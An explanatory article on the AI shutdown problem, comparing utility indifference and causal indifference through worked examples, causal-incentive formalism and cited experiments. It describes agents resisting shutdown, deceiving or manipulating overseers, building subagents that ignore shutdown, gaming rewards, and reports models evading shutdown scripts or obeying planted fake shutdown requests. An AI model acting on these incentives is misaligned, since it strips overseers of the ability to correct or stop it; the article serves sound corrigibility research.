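# Causal indifference and utility indifference: two designs for AI systems that accept shutdown and correction

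## What are the two proposals meant to achieve?

Utility indifference and causal indifference are two designs for AI agents that people can switch off. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Both designs change that objective so that the agent has nothing to gain from influencing the decision to shut it down. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016 to try to fix some of the earlier design's faults.

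The two proposals belong to the study of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction and shutdown by its overseers, the people entitled to order them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and reduced the subject to a small case that could be treated mathematically, called the shutdown problem. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order.

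### Why an agent would resist

Most objectives are easier to achieve if the agent pursuing them keeps running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". This doesn't require the agent to fear death. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the numbers by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest average. If the outcomes in which it keeps running score higher than those in which it stops, the agent will try to make stopping less likely, unless doing so would lose more expected utility than it gains. The agent has a similar reason to resist changes to its objective, because a future in which it pursues a different objective scores poorly by its present one. Soares and colleagues point out that this remains true when the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other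 objective, so it has a reason to deceive them about what it is maximising.

Thornley (2024) turned the argument into a theorem in *The shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under a handful of conditions on its preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcomes that follow from tampering, not about tampering itself.

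Thorstad (2026) challenges that condition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, using the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to, because the command changes its preference. Thorstad argues that an agent which gives some weight to what people want could behave the same way, especially since an order to stop is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Thorstad also cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which a shutdown script would stop models from reaching their next mathematics problem. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The objection is fair as a point about prediction, since not every set of goals leads to self-preservation. It helps a designer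 less, because it relies on the agent having roughly the right goals, and people want a shutdown button in case they got the goals wrong.

Newer models mostly stop when told to, though not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. The models could check the signature on each request. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repair, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. This resembles Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. However, Biyani and colleagues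 caution that an agent's stated reason does not establish its motive, and about half of the failures on software repair came with no stated reason.

A successful design must also make an agent stop only for people with the authority to stop it. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of runs on command-line tasks without the signature check, and in none with it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the experimenters had planted in files and query results.

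Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. The penalised agent still gains by steering its programmers' beliefs, so it has a reason to search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Even if the search fails, they argue, nobody should have built a system that runs it, just as nobody should fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Both indifference proposals follow this reasoning and try to remove the agent's motive for deceiving people or blocking the button.

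### A first action, a press, a second action

Soares and colleagues study the problem in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action. The overseers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The button represents correction in general and is simple enough to calculate with, but they do not expect anyone to install a literal one.

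The model starts with two objectives. The ordinary utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want done, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down properly after the shutdown button is pressed. Defining "properly" is itself difficult. If an agent halfway through putting up a building dropped control of its machines at once, it might endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantled everything it had started, it would stay active for days. The model assumes this is already settled. The remaining problem is how to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), where a₁ is the first action, o the observation and a₂ the second action.

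The agent picks a₂ last, when a₁ and o are already facts, and picks whatever maximises U. It picks a₁ to maximise an average over what it may observe:

E[U; a₁] = Σₒ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

Here A₂(a₁, o) is the second action the agent will choose. The term p(o; a₁) causes the problem. The probability of a press depends on the first action, so the agent can raise its average by changing that probability.

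The simplest combination uses U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Suppose the task is worth 10 without a press, a proper shutdown is worth 2 after one, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent's expected utility is 6. If it puts some effort into persuading its overseers not to press the button, and this lowers the value of the task to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent therefore has an incentive to persuade them. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 20, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed instead. Leaving the overseers alone yields 15, while provoking a press with a 90% chance of success yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, if the effort again lowers the value of the task to 9. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that someone else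 will press it.

When both cases are worth 10, the agent does worse by interfering. It gets 10 if it leaves the overseers alone, 9.1 if it discourages a button press and 9.9 if it provokes one. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, obtains the same three results from bets in a casino. They hold for any event that an expected-utility maximiser can make more or less likely. Utility indifference starts from the case of equal values and adds a compensation term to keep them equal.

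### What counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues listed their goals twice, once informally and once for the model, and the two lists differ. The informal list gives four properties of a corrigible agent. First, it at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Second, it does not try to manipulate or deceive them. Third, it tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about it. Fourth, it preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds subagents (other systems it creates or runs, including its own successors).

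The formal list has five requirements, all of them on the utility function U:

1. After a press, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get it pressed in some other way.
4. U favours building subagents and successors only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises the ordinary utility U_N.

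Only the informal criteria cover repairing or reporting faults. Suppose the wire behind the button corrodes, and the agent notices but does nothing about it. The agent has not prevented or caused a press, and it has built no disobedient subagent, so it does not clearly violate any of the formal criteria. It still falls short of the informal standard. Later authors have mostly kept to the narrower goal. Thornley notes in a footnote that corrigibility requires the agent to repair the button, while his own notion of a shutdownable agent does not. Thorstad explicitly sets aside manipulation, repair and the preservation of safety measures.

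Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements, and they saw a tension between requiring an agent to keep its subagents obedient and requiring it to maximise U_N otherwise. If the agent must give any amount of time and effort to keeping its subagents obedient, it may spend everything it has on checking that it can still shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof that no single reward function, maximised in the usual way, meets all five criteria throughout a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or overwrite its own reward.

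### Causes, evidence and incentives

To state the difference between the two proposals exactly takes a little causal vocabulary. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the shutdown problem as a chain:

first action → press → second action → shutdown → human utility

The entry "press" stands for a variable with two values, press and no press. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, define X as a direct cause of Y if changing X from outside, with every other variable held constant, can affect Y. For example, an arrow runs from rain to mud but not from mud to rain.

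The chain is the minimum, and a particular case may have more arrows. The first action can affect shutdown by a route other than the press, for instance if the agent has built a subagent that ignores the order. A press can also cut the power directly, whatever second action the agent prefers. Carey and Everitt separate the second action from the shutdown because an agent may decide to stop but no longer be able to.

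There are two ways to work out what follows from a press, and they can give different answers. Conditioning on the press means looking only at the cases in which it happens and seeing what else is true in them. Intervening, written do(X = x), means setting a variable to a value from outside. Mooij (2018) explains in *Causality I* that an intervention deletes every arrow pointing into the variable and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

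The barometer is the stock illustration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* includes a version of it. A drop in air pressure makes the barometer fall and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Invented figures for 100 days make the point. Pressure drops on 20 of them; the barometer falls on exactly those 20, and storms follow on 16. On the other 80 days there are 4 storms. Then

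P(storm | barometer falls) = 16/20 = 0.8

P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 20/100 = 0.2

An observed fall in a barometer's reading is evidence of low air pressure, and so of a storm. If somebody forces the reading down by hand every morning, it no longer depends on air pressure, and storms still come on 20 days in 100. An agent that conditions on a button press is like the person reading the barometer, because the press is evidence about whatever led to it. Intervening on the press removes that evidence.

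Diagrams also help to show what an agent stands to gain by controlling. The term for this is an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain with a question: if the agent could choose how its decision influences X, separately from everything else the decision does, would the choice matter to it? Formally, let X_d be the value that X would take under some alternative decision d, and let U be the agent's own objective. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

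E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

A causal diagram allows an incentive to control X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Take a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making the user more predictable. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Influencing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the incentive disappears.

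The posts may still change the user's opinions. An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that serves the objective, so side effects do not count, even when every optimal policy has them. The concept also differs from intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The incentive depends instead on whether control over the variable would help or hurt an optimal policy.

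When the agent's own objective is at the end of the shutdown chain, a path runs from the agent's first action through the button press to that objective. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to control the press, but it cannot show whether a given agent has one or how strong it is. The example with both cases worth 10 has the same arrows, and the agent there has no motive to interfere. Everitt and colleagues proved their test for diagrams with a single decision, so applying it to the first action means treating the rule for the second as already fixed. They mention this conversion, which comes from earlier work.

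### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent without an incentive to touch the button may still behave badly, through side effects or sheer neglect. Carey and Everitt therefore set a standard for behaviour, which they call shutdown instructability. It applies to a policy, the rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and it has three parts. In the formulas U is now the overseer's true utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and the probabilities and averages are those that hold under the agent's policy. (Their own notation has H = 0 for a press and S = 0 for shutdown.)

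Obedience means that the agent shuts down when told to:

P(shutdown | do(press)) = 1

Because the formula uses the intervention do(press), the agent must be ready to obey an order even in situations where none would have been given. If the formula only conditioned on a press, an agent could satisfy it by making presses impossible. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker standard that requires obedience only to presses that actually occur.

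Vigilance is a demand on the overseer, which the agent's policy has to secure with certainty: the overseer orders shutdown whenever it is needed. With I for the information the overseer has at that moment,

if E[U | I] < E[U with shutdown | I], then press

An overseer can press the shutdown button more often than necessary and still be vigilant. Always pressing it ensures vigilance even if the overseer has no information. Better information about the agent's plans lets the overseer remain vigilant with fewer presses. An agent that lies to the overseer or withholds information the overseer needs can break vigilance without interfering with the button.

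Caution closes a loophole. An agent might make itself so indispensable, say by taking over an electricity grid, that even a vigilant overseer would not dare to stop it. A cautious policy keeps the expected result of shutdown at or above neutral:

E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever shutdown would be better than continuing, a vigilant overseer presses the shutdown button and an obedient agent stops, so the overseer gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutting down every time, which caution guarantees has an average value of 0 or more.

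The running example in *Human Control* is a chatbot that gains by keeping its user in conversation. Suppose the conversation is worth +1 to half of all users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. A chatbot that does not influence its users' judgement and obeys them is worth 1/2 on average. Carey and Everitt give the same value for such a policy in their version. A chatbot that talks every user out of leaving is worth 0 on average, even though it may never disobey an order.

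The standard covers much of what the four informal marks require. Obedience includes assisting with shutdown. Carey and Everitt interpret it as also including the repair of safety measures, because the order must lead to an actual shutdown, and they define shutdown to include the subagents. Obedience therefore covers a broken link between the order and the shutdown, while vigilance covers a fault that keeps the overseer from seeing that an order is needed.

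The standard only partly excludes manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could meet it, provided the good outweighed the harm. The standard is also based on conduct and its consequences, whereas the informal criteria concern what an agent attempts. This makes the standard easier to test, but it also makes the verdict depend on the particular overseer and situation.

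Vigilance and caution are harder to build in than obedience because both refer to the overseer's true utility, and a programmer who could specify that utility would have much less need for a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) assesses a more recent design against both the formal requirements and the behavioural standard. The design offers a direct solution for obedience but leaves vigilance and caution to depend on the goal the designers started with.

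Utility indifference adds a compensation term to the shutdown utility so that, whatever the agent does first, its expected utility is the same given that the shutdown button is pressed as given that it is not. Causal indifference scores a policy in one world where an intervention causes the button to be pressed and in another where an intervention prevents it, and ignores any influence the policy has on whether the button is pressed.

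## How does utility indifference work, and where does it fail?

The plain mixture of ordinary utility and shutdown utility fails because someone has to pick a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this reward can be too low or too high. If an action costs some ordinary utility but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, the agent will prefer it to leaving the overseers alone whenever the reward is low enough (their Theorem 1). If a costly action makes a press more likely, the agent will prefer it whenever the reward is high enough (Theorem 2).

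The thresholds in the earlier example are easy to work out. Interfering there lowered the value of the task from 10 to 9 and moved the chance of a press from 50% to either 10% or 90%. With c for the shutdown reward, discouraging a press beats leaving the overseers alone if

0.9 × 9 + 0.1c > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, which means c < 7.75

and provoking a press beats it if

0.1 × 9 + 0.9c > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, which means c > 10.25

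The agent leaves the overseers alone when the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025. A more capable agent will probably find ways to interfere that lose it less, so the reward has to be closer to 10, the value of carrying on.

Fixing the reward at exactly 10 solves the problem only until circumstances change. The agent has a motive to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it wins a lottery and can now achieve 15, and a motive to cause one if a setback leaves it able to achieve only 5. The value of a shutdown can also change, because a proper shutdown includes shutting down any subagents the agent has built. The reward therefore has to change as the agent acts and learns.

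### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010) first proposed such an adjustment in *Utility indifference*. The paper imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that planned to turn on people would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful betrayal, it would have no reason to do so, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler. The explosives would then still work when people needed them.

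To set the two values equal by hand, the designers would have to know how much the AI valued betrayal, and if they knew that they would simply make betrayal worthless. Armstrong's method does not require this knowledge. The detonator works through a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. X almost always comes out as 1, which sets off the explosives. Very rarely it comes out as 0, and nothing happens. Now take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E₁ be those in which X = 1 and E₀ those in which X = 0, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be their average utilities under the AI's original utility function u. The new function v keeps the original value for every world in E₀. For a world ω in E₁ it is

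v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Worlds with an explosion now score the same on average as worlds where the detonator fails. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X no longer depend on how likely the explosion is. A quantum measurement works here because its probability stays constant. If the AI could discover in advance that X = 0 was impossible, U(E₀) would be zero divided by zero.

The method covers only the safeguard that designers build it around. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a blog post on the same idea, observed that the AI would act as if the detonator were certain to fail. It would still avoid alarming the person in the room, who might have other ways to stop it, and would seem cooperative until none of those could work. Armstrong agreed but replied that the AI might at least disable the other safeguards first, which would give people some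 time.

Armstrong's report also warns about AI systems that improve themselves. Such an AI would probably keep the adjustment when it rewrote its utility function, but this is not guaranteed. It might also raise the value of betrayal in worlds where X never happens, which the adjustment does not affect.

### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to the shutdown button and leave out the random event. Their utility function is

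U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) without a press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) after a press

where the compensation term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The term adds what the agent would have expected to achieve without a press and subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down.

The definition is not circular, even though the compensation f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which includes f. The value of f varies only with the first action, so by the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a constant that adds the same amount to every option and leaves their order unchanged. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever maximises U_S, which means that it tries to shut down properly (Theorem 3). This determines its second action, which can then be used to calculate f.

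The effect on the first action follows in three steps. Without a press, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a₁]. After a press, it expects

E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

because the two shutdown terms cancel. If p is the probability of a press, its overall expectation is

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p · E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

The probability of a press has dropped out. Applied to the running example, with a shutdown reward of 2, the compensation term gives these results:

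| First action | Value of task | Chance of a press | Score under plain mixture | Compensation | Score with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseers alone | 10 | 50% | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 7 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 7 | 9 |

The agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected ordinary utility given no press (Theorem 4), so it won't give up any of that utility to make a press more or less likely. It therefore chooses its first action exactly as an agent would if it pursued only U_N and believed that no press would come (Theorem 5). But it still shuts down if a press does come. It doesn't need false beliefs to behave this way, and may predict the press correctly.

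Every first action must leave some chance of a press and some chance of no press, because otherwise one of the averages in the compensation term would not exist. Carey and Everitt state this condition explicitly. The last line of their algorithm seems to contain a misprint. After a press, it adds the compensation to the ordinary utility instead of the shutdown utility. As written, the line would give the agent no reason to shut down.

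### Machinery that ignores the order

The cancellation that removes the agent's incentive to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed also removes its incentive to remain able to shut down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines after a press, or slightly more convenient software that ignores the press.

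Suppose that with the obedient software the project is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 2. The other software adds 1 to ordinary utility and takes 100 off shutdown utility, since the machines would keep running after the order to stop. The two options then compare as follows:

| | Obedient software | Software that ignores a press |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility without a press | 10 | 11 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 2 | −98 |
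| Compensation | 8 | 109 |
| Score after a press, with compensation | 10 | 11 |

The agent writes the software that ignores a press. It would do so even if it thought a press was 99% likely, and even if the loss were a million instead of 100 (Theorem 6). When the press comes, the agent wants to shut everything down but no longer can. Theorem 3 guarantees what the agent will try to do after a press, not that it can succeed.

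The plain mixture does better here. With a 50% chance of a press, it gives the obedient software a score of 6 and the other software −43.5. The obedient software scores higher whenever the chance of a press is above about 1%. Utility indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the press, but it also removes the motive to prepare for one.

The same applies whenever the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. It gives no weight to keeping the shutdown mechanism working. It would write obedient software if that happened to be better for the project, and it would have no preference if obedient and disobedient software were equally good. Soares and colleagues think this fault will be hard to repair, because it follows from requiring the agent to behave exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed.

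Armstrong's 2010 formula has the same weakness because it subtracts U(E₁), including any harm that occurs only in the worlds where X = 1. According to Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Utility indifference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein raised this objection. Their general advice was never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function. They also argue that the designers of an agent that makes several choices in a row face a dilemma over how it should treat later changes in its compensation.

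The agent could judge its plans by the compensation it has now. In the machinery example this is 8, so a press after writing the disobedient software would score −98 + 8 = −90, and the agent would avoid writing it. But it would disapprove of its future self, which would recalculate the compensation as 109, so its preferences would be inconsistent over time. Alternatively, the agent could include the recalculated compensation in its plans. Its preferences are then consistent, but anything that ruins a shutdown also raises the compensation by the same amount. The agent therefore behaves as if it cared only about U_N, and if it can modify itself, it won't keep a shutdown function that interferes with maximizing U_N.

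*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) extended utility indifference to agents that acquire their values over time, so that they would not manipulate the process. Soares and colleagues write that this version avoids the machinery failure, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar and serves anyone with a wristband. Staff check the ID of one attendee in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes at the door. The robot gives everyone a wristband anyway, because each one lets it sell another drink. This earns it an average of 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.50 if it gave wristbands only to people who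 looked old enough.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the robot a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar. This reward equals the most the robot could still have earned under the first job's rewards, minus what it expects to earn in the second job. The robot now gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough, and it still serves everyone who has one.

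They acknowledge that the correction isn't stable, since a robot that deleted it would expect no gain or loss. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the second job, so that the robot keeps a small stake in that job. A similar discount would help in the machinery example. If the compensation term subtracted only 95% of the expected shutdown utility, and a press had a 50% chance, the obedient software would score 10.05 and the other software 8.55, so the agent would write the obedient software.

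However, the agent would no longer be quite indifferent to the press. With obedient software, a press would score 10.1 and no press 10, so the agent would have a slight motive to cause one. If it had machinery that it couldn't stop, a press would score 6.1 and no press 11, so it would have a strong motive to prevent the press just when the overseers most needed to know about the fault. A larger discount gives the agent more reason to keep shutdown working, but also more reason to interfere with the button.

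### Learning agents that never expect an interruption

Some simpler agents accept interruptions without any compensation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay inside, although its designers would rather have it fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of the world it is learning about. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be right without any further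 interruptions.

Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It values each situation by the best action available next, so an action forced on the agent does not distort what it learns. Sarsa, another standard method, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa learn, after an interruption, from an action the agent would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

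These results leave out most of what makes the shutdown problem hard. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has written a correct reward function, so the results do not cover mistaken objectives. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The interruption mechanism is part of the agent, and the agent cannot rewrite itself. According to Arbital, a Q-learner does not resist interruptions because it cannot represent them. This explanation would not apply to an agent that understood that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of an interruption that the agent knows about in advance and should prepare for, such as one every night at 2 a.m.

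### An arm that presses the button on tails

Utility indifference can also fail before a press, by giving the agent a motive to press the shutdown button itself, which the compensation term was supposed to remove. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent observes whether the button has been pressed and how a coin has landed. Its ordinary utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

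If the agent only watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, and

E[U_N | no press; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so

E[U_N | no press; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down having achieved nothing. But its compensation raises the score for that outcome to 10, the value of the cases without a press, and the coin now lands heads in all of those cases.

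This doesn't contradict Theorem 4. The theorem rules out sacrificing ordinary utility to change the probability of a press, but the arm changes which outcomes occur together with a press. Once the arm exists, the absence of a press is evidence of heads, and the agent's calculation treats this evidence as if it improved the coin's result. Soares and colleagues compare this reasoning to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as a policy of "managing the news".

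The fault can make an agent reckless. Suppose it has a choice between a safe project worth 9 and a gamble with a 1% chance of yielding 10 and a 99% chance of yielding nothing, which has an expected value of 0.1. If the agent arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the gamble fails, the gamble scores 10 and beats the safe project, and the agent gets itself shut down in 99 cases out of 100. If it cannot reach the button, it might commit itself to provoking a press whenever the gamble fails.

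The agent also has a motive to prevent presses that follow good news. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the cases without a press are all tails and score 0, so the agent gains 5 by removing the arm. Similarly, if the overseers tended to shut the agent down whenever it received what it regarded as very good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency. The news might be good only according to a mistaken U_N, and the overseers would then have the most reason to step in.

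Armstrong's original design handles this case better because of its random event, X. In the blog post's comments, a reader proposed buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost. Armstrong replied, and the reader accepted, that the adjustment compares only worlds with the same history up to X. When the detonator goes off, the ticket has already lost, so the AI's score for dying is the value of surviving with a losing ticket. For the same reason, if the shutdown signal passed through such an event, a press on tails would score 0 and the arm would gain the agent nothing. This works only if the agent cannot influence X.

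The original design still leads to bad bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet against heads at any odds, as if it were convinced that heads is impossible. They call this effective disbelief and suggest uses for it. But in the detonator example, the AI would bet 1,000 to win 1 that the detonator will fail. It would almost always lose, though its score after an explosion would be the same as if it had won.

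Giving the two cases fixed weights doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital considers an agent that always weights a press at 25% and no press at 75%, whatever the true probability. This agent has no motive to change the probability of a press, but it still conditions on whether one occurs. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad according to U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if this had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%.

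Soares and colleagues thought the coin failure might be easier to fix than the machinery failure. They suggested replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, in which an outside intervention that prevented a press would not change the coin's chance of landing tails.

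## How does causal indifference remove the motive to influence the button?

Causal indifference turns that suggestion into an objective. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The first term in the agent's score is the ordinary utility its policy would achieve if an outside force held the button up. The second is the shutdown utility the policy would achieve if an outside force pushed the button down. The real probability of a press appears in neither term, so the agent can't raise its score by changing that probability.

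A policy includes a rule for the second action, which the agent takes after seeing whether the button was pressed, so the agent can do what is best for the ordinary task in the world without a press and what is best for shutting down in the world with one. The agent takes the first action before it sees the button, so the same first action has to work in both worlds. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for a press, but no reason to cause or prevent one.

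In the diagram of the shutdown problem, with the agent's own utility at the end, the intervention deletes the first arrow:

first action ╳ press → second action → shutdown → agent's utility

The later arrows remain, as does any other route from the first action to the shutdown, such as the one through the software the agent writes for its machines. The agent therefore still cares whether it will be able to stop. Carey and Everitt classify the design as a path-specific objective, which counts only effects along chosen causal routes.

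The same cut applies to utility indifference, because that agent also acts as if it could not affect the press. But utility indifference considers only the case without a press and conditions on it, which leaves the agent free to manage the news. Causal indifference considers the cases with and without a press, and it intervenes on the press instead of conditioning on it. It also needs no compensation term, so it never subtracts the shutdown utility, and unlike utility indifference it still works if some action would make a press impossible.

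### The coin and the machinery again

Causal indifference gives different results in the two examples where utility indifference failed, the arm that presses the button on tails and the software that ignores a press. The table uses assumed utilities of 2 for a proper shutdown in both examples and −0.1 for building the arm.

| First action | U_N with no press imposed | U_S with a press imposed | Sum |
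|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Build the arm | 4.9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Write obedient software | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Write software that ignores a press | 11 | −98 | −87 |

If an outside force holds the button up, the arm can't press it, and the coin still lands tails half the time. The arm would only use up resources, so the agent doesn't build it. The agent also gains nothing by removing an arm that somebody else has built to press the button on heads. The reckless gamble from the previous section loses its appeal too, because promising to press the button if the gamble fails no longer raises the gamble's score.

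In the machinery example, the convenient software gains 1 in the world without a press and loses 100 in the world with one, so the agent writes the obedient software. Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this result for a shutdown utility that subtracts a penalty k if the agent fails to shut down. If the agent has any obedient policy available, a large enough k makes it choose one. The matching theorem for utility indifference assumes that the agent will still be able to obey after its preferred first action, and this assumption fails in the machinery example. The obedience they prove for causal indifference is also the stronger kind, because it covers orders in situations where the overseer would not have given one. Both theorems assume vigilance and caution rather than deriving them from the design.

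### From a remark to a formula

Getting from counterfactual reasoning in general to this objective took several attempts. In October 2014 Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2014), presented the shutdown paper in an online forum post, *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, and two readers took up the suggestion in the comments.

A reader named Karl proposed calculating the compensation separately for each observation. If the button was pressed and the coin landed tails, the agent would receive what tails would have been worth without a press, which is 0. This removes the motive to build the arm. However, Karl's agent chooses its first action as if it would keep pursuing U_N after a press, so it still has no reason to write obedient software.

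Another reader, lackofcheese, tried to fix the machinery example by having the agent maximise E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press]. This closely resembles causal indifference, but it conditions on the press instead of intervening on it. Karl replied that the agent would now try to get the button pressed after bad news for the ordinary task, and try to prevent a press after bad news for the shutdown utility.

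In the version that lackofcheese then settled on, the agent chooses its first action as if it will have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever it observes. Soares rewrote this with interventions:

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] without a press

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] after a press

Each line of the formula adds the value of the case that did not happen. The agent's second action can't change this added value, so the agent still shuts down after the button is pressed. Soares thought the formula seemed to meet all the requirements in the paper, but expected it to have faults nobody had noticed yet.

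Armstrong found a bad bet in the same discussion. Suppose the overseers are certain to press the button, and somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of ordinary utility now and gets 2 back if there is no press. The agent should refuse, since it is sure to lose 1, but its choice depends on how the deal is worded. If the return depends on whether people push the button, the agent refuses, because the intervention changes the state of the button and not what people do to it. If the return depends on the state of the button, the agent accepts, because it gains 1 in the imagined world without a press. So8res conceded the point. A designer therefore has to specify exactly which variable the intervention sets. Taylor later raised bad bets as one of two objections to causal indifference.

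### What the intervention adds

Giving the two cases fixed weights is not enough without an intervention, as Arbital's asteroid example showed.

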